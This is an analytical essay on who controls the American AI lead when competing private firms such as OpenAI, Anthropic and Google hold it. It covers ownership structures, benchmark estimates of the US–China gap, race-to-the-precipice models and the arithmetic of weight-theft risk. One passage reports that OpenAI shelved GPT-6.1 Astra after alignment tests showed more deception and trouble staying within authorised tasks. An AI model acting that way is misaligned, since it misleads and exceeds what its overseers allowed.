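# Whether a country has an AI lead when competing private firms hold it

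## What a national AI lead is, and who holds the American one

A national lead in artificial intelligence is the time by which one country's best developer is ahead of a rival country's best developer. The United States has such a lead over China. The policy analyst Chan put it at "several months or more" in April 2026 testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). The models behind that estimate belong to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. The US government trained none of these models. The three strongest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete with one another for customers, staff and computing power.

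Suppose a president offered to share the American lead with an ally or with China in return for a concession. The offer would immediately raise the questions of what the other side would receive and whose consent the president would need before anyone could deliver it.

### What there is to share

The model weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most portable part of a lead, and anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished know-how about training that lets a developer do more with the same computing power. Computing power means data centres full of specialised chips, and it limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it. The staff are the researchers and engineers who carry much of the know-how in their heads, including the many approaches that failed.

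If the American developer shared only a model's weights, they would soon be outdated. The developer would keep training new models, and a recipient that couldn't build on the weights would be as far behind as before within a few months, the length of the lead. Know-how would stay useful for longer. Computing power is the hardest part to move. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations. A country with a frontier model's weights but few chips could run the model for a ministry or two, but not for its whole economy.

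### Two claims and five powers

"America leads in AI" can mean that the best developers are in the United States, a descriptive claim that Chan's testimony supports. It can also mean that the American government can use the lead as its own, which is a claim about control. The first claim does not imply the second. France leads the world in luxury goods, but that does not mean a French president can offer another government the use of Hermès's workshops.

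The claim about control is too vague to test as it stands. It becomes testable when broken into five powers that a state may or may not have over a private lead:

- See it. Officials find out what a developer's models can do, including the models it has not released. A government office that tests a new model before the public gets it is using this power. Segal doubts that governments have much of it, because the leading labs understand the technology better than their regulators do and a sudden jump in ability could catch officials unprepared.

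- Stop its use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and the company took both offline, as Fortune (2026) reported.

- Direct it. The state decides what the model does and for whom. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or discourages agencies and contractors from using a supplier. Segal points out that Claude, Anthropic's model, was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time.

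- Own it. The state holds the company, part of its stock or the model itself. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

- Hand it over. The state delivers the weights, the know-how or dependable access to another government. For example, a team from a Japanese ministry flies home from San Francisco with a copy of a model and Washington's permission to run it.

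A state can have some of these powers and lack others. The order of June 2026 took two models away from their users, but it gave no official the means to make Anthropic's engineers build a third. To share the lead, a government needs the power to hand it over. In practice it also needs some power to see what the companies have, since a president has to know what the offer includes, and some power to direct the companies, because they control the servers that hold the weights and employ the people who can make the models work abroad.

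Ownership matters less than one might expect. A 5% stake in OpenAI would bring the government money and perhaps some influence, but would not entitle it to a board seat.

### Who owns and controls the developers

The reason is that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every member of OpenAI's board and holds 26% of its stock, as *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains. Other investors have put in large sums but have less control over the company. Microsoft had about 27% after a restructuring in October 2025, The Decoder reported, though OpenAI has since sold new shares to others. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. SoftBank now owns about 13%, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%*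 (2026), and Amazon about 5%, according to 环球网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026).

OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. It ruled out a listing for 2026 while its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

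A president who wanted OpenAI's weights would therefore go first to its board, which a nonprofit appoints, and then perhaps to Microsoft. Chambers reported in *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership* that, under the terms of October 2025, Microsoft keeps intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Whether those rights would let Microsoft block a transfer depends on the contract. At the least, another government would get for free something Microsoft had paid billions for.

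Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its biggest outside shareholders are Amazon and Google, which are also its competitors. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), citing the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting stock.

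Two special shares carry control of Anthropic. A company that its seven co-founders set up holds one, with 50.1% of the voting power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the other, which lets it appoint a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this to mean that the founders will run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will take over only when enough of them have left.

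The consent that counts at Anthropic is that of a few named people. A government that bought every other share on the market would still lose a stockholder vote. The two controlling shares carry no claim to the company's economic value, so Porcaro hypothesizes that a government that seized only those two might owe far less than $1.5 trillion in compensation. Porcaro expects that shareholders would sue, engineers might leave and a court might well be sceptical. Losing the engineers seems the most serious of these risks for anyone who wants the lead itself, because the staff are part of that lead.

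Google DeepMind raises fewer of these questions. Alphabet, Google's listed parent, owns all of it and supplies it with in-house chips and data centres. Alphabet's founders and other leaders hold a class of its stock with ten votes a share.

Two other American companies are also relevant, Meta and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes, on Porcaro's figures. Meta's Llama family was once the standard choice among open-weight models, those whose weights anyone may download. Governments can get such a model without asking, so none can offer it to another as a favour. Elon Musk's xAI develops its own models and reportedly also rents computing power to a rival, Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

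If Washington promised another country large-scale use of Claude, it would need more than Anthropic's agreement. Somebody would also have to provide the chips, most likely Amazon or Google, which sell their own models. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google up to July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon up to April 2036, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the prospectus, as Lichtenberg quotes it, Anthropic describes these three companies as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and it warns that they may put their own computing needs first.

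Because several firms hold the lead, the home margin also matters. This is the time by which the leading firm is ahead of the next firm in the same country. Suppose the national lead is six months and the home margin is one month. If the second-placed firm gave its weights to the rival country, the rival would be one month behind the best American model instead of six. A single firm, even the runner-up, could then give away most of the lead once. A promise to continue sharing would be much harder to keep, because every leading firm would have to take part. Any firm that stayed out could pull ahead and leave the recipient behind again.

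### How American the American lead is

The descriptive claim also depends on which labs count as American. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its Californian research group, in 2023. The combined organisation still has its headquarters in London. Chan lists Google DeepMind among American labs without comment, which is reasonable if ownership determines a lab's nationality. But much of the work is done in Britain, by people who live under British law, and nobody can divide the weights of a jointly built model into British and American portions. A president who offered DeepMind's share of the lead to a third country would need Alphabet's agreement, and the British government would probably want a say.

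Foreign companies own stakes in the other two firms. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest owners, with 13%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, bought Anthropic stock in a $26 billion private sale alongside the November listing. Neither stake brings control, but both companies have an interest in what the US government does with the lead.

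The staff are harder to count. Segal writes that the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers while China trains close to half of those in the top tier. If both statements are right, a fair number of the people who maintain the American lead must have studied in China. This has practical consequences for the state, because a rule that treats people differently by nationality, like the order of June 2026, can affect a developer's own researchers as well as its customers abroad.

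### Who pays, and why a state laboratory was different

The federal government pays for little of this. According to Segal, it invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Private spending has grown substantially since then, and Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Anthropic's share sale raised about 25 times the federal government's $3.3 billion.

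These comparisons somewhat overstate private spending relative to federal spending. The federal figure leaves out the Pentagon, and much of the $650 billion goes into data centres that also serve ordinary cloud customers, which a federal budget would not count as research. Even so, defence spending on AI would have to be many times the civilian figure to bring the federal total close to private spending. Researchers at OpenAI, who have an interest in the point, wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country.

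Segal recalls that public money and public research drove earlier American discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. A government that runs its own laboratory holds all five powers. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the government paid for it and owned what it produced. Officials could see the work because they supervised it. When Washington later decided how much to tell the British, it had no shareholders to consult. The project also had no customers, whereas a frontier AI developer earns its revenue by letting customers, many of them abroad, use its best product.

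Private ownership alone does not determine who controls an AI developer, though. China's leading developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also companies, and Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command of them, even where their interests diverge from the state's. The American government has no comparable standing arrangement with its developers. Segal takes the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as proof that there is no predictable balance between the government and these firms.

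Private firms even do most of the work of guarding the lead. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relates from a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put a retired director of the National Security Agency on its board, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats the protection of its technology as "a matter of national importance".

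## Measurements of the lead between countries and between firms

In 2026, testers estimated that leading Chinese models were two to eight months behind the best American ones, and one model received both the lowest and the highest estimate. The testers disagree partly because they trust different tests. The rest of the disagreement comes from what each tester counts as a lead, and simple arithmetic can explain that part.

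### National lead and home margin

Choose a capability, such as a particular score on a test, and let T(x) be the date on which developer x first reaches it. Then:

National lead = earliest T among the rival country's developers − earliest T among the home country's developers

Home margin = T of the second home developer to arrive − T of the first

Suppose the American firms A, B and C reach the capability in months 0, 1 and 2, and the best Chinese firm reaches it in month 6. The national lead is six months, and the home margin, A's lead over B, is one month. If A had gone bankrupt beforehand, the national lead would be five months, which is the original lead minus the home margin. Some US government plans might work only once all three firms have the capability, such as a promise that an ally may buy it from any of them. For such a plan, the lead runs from month 2 to month 6, which is four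 months.

The home margin is the part of the national lead that depends on a single firm. In the example, it is one month out of six. If B and C had both needed until month 5, A alone would account for five of the six months, and a president negotiating over the American lead would in effect be negotiating over A's lead.

The measured lead also depends on the score chosen. The lead at the current best score is still growing, because the rival has not yet reached that score. Testers therefore usually take the rival's best model and find the date on which anyone in the leading group first did as well, so that both dates are known.

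### The gap on public indexes

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leading model with the best open-weight model as of 3 December 2026, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

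On 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the same gap was 64 days. Neither model's score changed in the 29 days between. A backward-looking gap grows daily until the trailing side releases a better model, then drops. An estimate made the day before a Chinese release therefore shows a much larger US lead than one made the day after.

Even 64 days overstates the lag between countries, because a company has a capability before it releases the weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days.

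American firms also release open-weight models. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. On this measure, Amazon is further behind Anthropic than the Chinese firm Moonshot is.

The gap has no obvious trend. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at 95. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026, though he did not take the date very seriously. Raschka later measured a gap of 93 days for that date. In the same post, Dborin repeats the exercise for 18 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and finds an average gap of just under five months that hardly changes over the period.

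Other indexes give similar averages. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index value to its expected score, so it can compare models from different years even after the older tests have become too easy. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier on this index by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

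Converting points into months can give a result that is well off. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of the index's frontier found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take nearly seven months, not four. The mismatch is probably because the best score rises in jumps. A developer that has just caught up with the spring's leader can be many points below the summer's leader without being many months behind.

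### The US government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, reports longer gaps. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and test tasks as questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

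pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of that size means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as good.

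DeepSeek's own published results would instead put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. The two sets of results differ because they come from different tests. In three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent, within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI built in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

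Unpublished tests are better evidence here because developers can train on public ones, either on purpose or by accident when the answers are online. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found the same pattern, with open-weight models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI, an arm of the American government, committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them by result to flatter American models. The set could still favour the kinds of work that American developers concentrate on.

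CAISI's next subject was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On Artificial Analysis' index, by contrast, the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with GPT-5.4 and gets a lag of 3.4 months. The estimates for the two models, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compare as follows:

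| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis' index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis' index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity only | 4 |
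| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis' index, from Raschka's data | 2 |

The CAISI figures are probably more accurate about what a Chinese model can do on work it has never seen. They predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, but if CAISI's approach would add two to six months to that model's lag, as it did for the other two, the American lead in late 2026 was roughly four to eight months. This is a rough extrapolation from two cases, though it fits Chan's estimate from April. Chan also testified that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, explains only part of how closely Chinese labs follow.

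### One lead for each skill

Most government departments need a more specific measure than an average over many skills. A cyber defence agency, for example, needs to know the gap in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave the estimate in its title for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, using a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index.

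Even within hacking, the answer depends on how well a model must perform to count as having the skill. The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 in July. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so in six or seven. China therefore had the capability in July if a single success is enough, but not if an attacker needs the model to work most of the time. On another test, in which models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, the best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

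Woodward and Rogoyski (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026) point out that the institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests. Ordinary customers get a more restricted product, so the lead the public can use is smaller than the one the institutes measured.

Kimi K3.1 Pro got further than any earlier open-weight model. On three new simulated networks, it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Closed models had also improved, and UK AISI judges that the gap has broadly held. Counting from June to October, Kimi's lag in hacking is about four months, against less than two on the general index. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, so a general lead can't be converted into a lead in hacking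 with a fixed correction.

The indexes also leave out much of what AI is used for. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI in factories, hospitals and robots than about building the most capable model. The Chinese company Unitree says that it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If T(x) were the date of the five-thousandth humanoid robot, China might well have the lead.

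### How close the American firms are to one another

The same indexes measure the home margin. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong ranks roughly equal with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. The home margin was therefore about a week at that level of capability.

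On Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index, the lead changed hands like this:

- In the summer Anthropic was first with Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.
- On 28 October Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model then open only to selected users, as Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).
- By mid-November Anthropic was first again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks that model first of 74, with 65 points.
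- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place, and on 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as a small gain over Carbon. It came third.

Google held first place for three weeks at most. Across both indexes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held a first place between September and November. A government that had signed an exclusive agreement with the leading developer in late October would have had a third-placed partner by mid-November.

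Rapid turnover among the leading firms is weak evidence about the country's position. While the three firms changed order, Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed behind whichever one led. In the terms of the worked example, A, B and C kept changing order, and the Chinese firm arrived after the first of them each time. Because A, B and C were within a month or so of one another, removing any one of them would have shortened the national lead only a little.

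The count also depends on which country a tester assigns to Google. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom in one data table, but lists the later Gemini 3.5 Flash under the United States in its table for the open-weight comparison. Under the first classification, the United Kingdom overtook the United States on 28 October and lost the lead within three weeks.

### Models that the public cannot test

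All of these figures rest on release dates, and a developer has a model before it releases it. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If both sides hold models back, the relation is:

Actual lead = measured lead + American delay − Chinese delay

If an American firm has a measured lead of two months over a Chinese firm, but held its model for three months before release while the Chinese firm held its own for one, the actual lead is four months. Firms keep most of these delays secret, so nobody outside them can calculate the actual lead.

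The delay before American firms release their models is probably not small. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the strongest can be released safely. If so, the public indexes understate how far ahead the best American developer is, unless Chinese firms are holding back models that are stronger still.

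Developers disclose some restrictions on their models. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, the safeguards diverted about 8 percent of the tasks to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Fable 5's place in the index was therefore based partly on Opus 4.8's answers.

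CAISI can sometimes test models that are not publicly available. Its July tables include Mythos Preview, an early model in the restricted line, which earned 57 percent of the available points on the browser-attack test, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. An official who knew only the publicly available models would have underestimated the American lead in that skill by almost half. On CAISI's other main hacking test, Mythos Preview did no better than GPT-5.5.

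Unreleased Chinese models are harder for Americans to assess. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, which it cannot do with a closed model. CAISI and UK AISI evaluated Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall cybersecurity score for it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so this problem may be small now, but it would grow if they stopped.

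A company's decision about one model can change the rankings. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved it in late September because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

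OpenAI's best public model was therefore still GPT-6 Astra when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Franzen reports that Kimi beat it on Artificial Analysis' ranking. If GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor, as new versions usually are, OpenAI's public models may have fallen behind a Chinese company's because of its safety decision rather than any loss of technical ability. OpenAI regained the lead in November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

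The United States kept its lead during those weeks because OpenAI had rivals at home. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level on 1 September, according to Raschka's data, and Google's Carbon came out five days after Kimi. If OpenAI had been the only American frontier developer, the same decision would have looked from abroad like the end of the American lead.

Axios reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If every leading American firm did so, Chinese models would probably overtake the public American ones within months, and the published indexes would show a Chinese lead even if the American lead, counting internal models, were growing.

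## Theory of rivalry within a leading country

When OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, its American rivals preserved the country's lead. Rivalry also has drawbacks, which researchers have tried to calculate with simple models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known one. In one version, a leader with a close rival gives up caution to stay ahead, and the top American firms are often only weeks apart.

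### The race model

Suppose n teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

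A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds one, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Start with the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

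s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en)

Every team takes full precautions (s = 1) if μ is at least as large as en. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so cutting corners gains little. A larger n makes teams less careful because each expects to lose anyway and so has less to protect. A team with no rivals would gain nothing by cutting corners and would take full precautions.

When each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams gamble more than strong ones. When everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e (up to 1), where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. Δ is the model's counterpart to the home margin. Under full enmity and with μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

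| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity to 0.5 cuts the three-team figures to 0, 25 and 32 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They were surprised to find that ignorance is safest.

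For some combinations of values, adding teams lowers the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### What later models say about information

The finding about information has not held up well in models where firms can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

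If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader builds a lead of a chosen size and then, without a government order, waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder when a firm can hide its progress for a time, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

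The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, so knowing about a close rival can only tempt them to lower it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and retaliate, which is closer to how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic behave. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis also suggests that the unreleased models at these companies make mutual restraint less likely. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises other work with a similar result, that publishing capabilities reduces risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

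A public safety warning can still lead a competitor to speed up. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory is more likely to have made fast progress if its tests have found a hazard. A competitor that sees a public warning therefore also learns that the laboratory has probably moved ahead. The competitor speeds up if the contracts it could still win are worth more than the added risk, but would be discouraged if the laboratory's lead were too large to close. A competitor only weeks behind would speed up, so the leading firm has a reason not to warn publicly. It could still warn the government privately if it trusted officials to keep the warning secret.

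People seem to behave roughly as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development, even at substantial risk to themselves. Their general appetite for risk explained little of this, though they were more careful when the risk to themselves was high. The setting was highly simplified, and a company's board has more time and more advisers than the participants had.

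According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Stafford and Trager found that a leader who is far enough ahead gains by giving a laggard some technology if the laggard leaves the race in return. The leading American firms are probably too close together to make such a bargain with each other. A national lead of several months might be enough for a bargain with China, but the president would be offering technology that the firms hold.

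### Reading safety as security

*Racing to the Precipice* is about accidents, not theft, but security slows a developer much as other precautions do. Engineers wait for permission to use the weights, and managers turn away good candidates whom they can't vet. So s could stand for security, and 1 − s for the chance that a foreign state copies the winner's AI model. This extends the paper's model, and some of its assumptions fit theft badly.

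One is the assumption that a disaster leaves everybody with nothing, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out in its own account of the model. A company whose weights have been copied still has them and can go on selling access. Suppose instead that a theft costs every firm a share k of its payoff. The calculation for firms that know nobody's capability then gives

chance of theft = 1/k − μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

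With three firms, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of theft is 33 percent if theft destroys the whole payoff (k = 1) and 67 percent if it destroys three quarters. If it destroys 60 percent or less, the firms spend nothing on security and theft is certain. Real firms would spend something, because customers and insurers would object if they didn't, but the less a theft hurts a firm, the less security it will choose.

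The race model also ignores the security of every team except the winner. If a country's leading firm is six months ahead of foreign rivals but only one month ahead of the second domestic firm, perfect security at the leading firm would protect only one month of the national lead, because a spy could steal from the second firm. The other five months depend on security at every domestic firm close to the front.

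### The arithmetic of many holders

If each of n firms has the same yearly chance p of losing its model, and the thefts are independent, then

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each firm's yearly risk, p, is 10 percent, the combined yearly risk is 10 percent with one firm, 27 percent with three and 41 percent with five. Over five years, the risk is 41 percent with one firm and 79 percent with three. To bring the combined yearly risk for three firms down to 10 percent, each firm would have to cut its own risk to about 3.5 percent.

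The 10 percent is an assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence about p, because three firms that each ran a 10 percent annual risk would still have a 39 percent chance of getting through three years without a loss, and victims may not notice or admit a theft. The record of actual leaks, which includes routes other than stolen weights, needs separate treatment.

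The firms' risks are also probably not independent. Some developers rent computing power from the same companies, so a flaw in one cloud or one kind of chip could expose several developers at once. The next table keeps each firm's risk at 10 percent but varies how much of it comes from a cause that would affect every firm.

| Firms | All risks separate | Half of each firm's risk shared | All risk shared |
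|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |

The more the firms have in common, the less a merger would improve security. Merging three firms that rent the same data centres would remove only the part of the risk that comes from their separate staff, offices and software.

The formula also holds p fixed when the number of firms changes, although a spy agency would presumably concentrate its effort on a single national project. Economists often model such conflicts as a contest. In the simplest version, the chance of theft is the attacker's effort divided by the combined effort of both sides. If an attacker puts 1 unit of effort into each of three firms and each firm puts 9 into defence, each firm has a 10 percent risk of theft, and the chance of at least one theft is 27 percent. If the firms merge and both sides pool their effort, the attacker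 has 3 units against the defender's 27, and the risk falls to 10 percent. The attacker would have to raise its effort from 3 units to 10 to restore the 27 percent risk.

That result depends on the defenders pooling their effort. If the merged project kept only one of the three security departments, the contest would be 3 against 9 and the risk would be 25 percent, hardly better than before. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a more detailed contest, in which both sides invest in AI and the attacker's AI weakens the defences. In this model, an attacker gains more from each extra unit of investment when the defender has invested more, so strong defences can attract stronger attacks.

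### Who pays for secrecy and who pays for a leak

A company pays the whole cost of its security but bears only part of the loss when that security fails. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes the harm stolen models do to the developer's business from the harm they do to society if someone uses them maliciously. Rival domestic firms also lose because they then face a foreign competitor with a better product, and the government loses part of the national lead.

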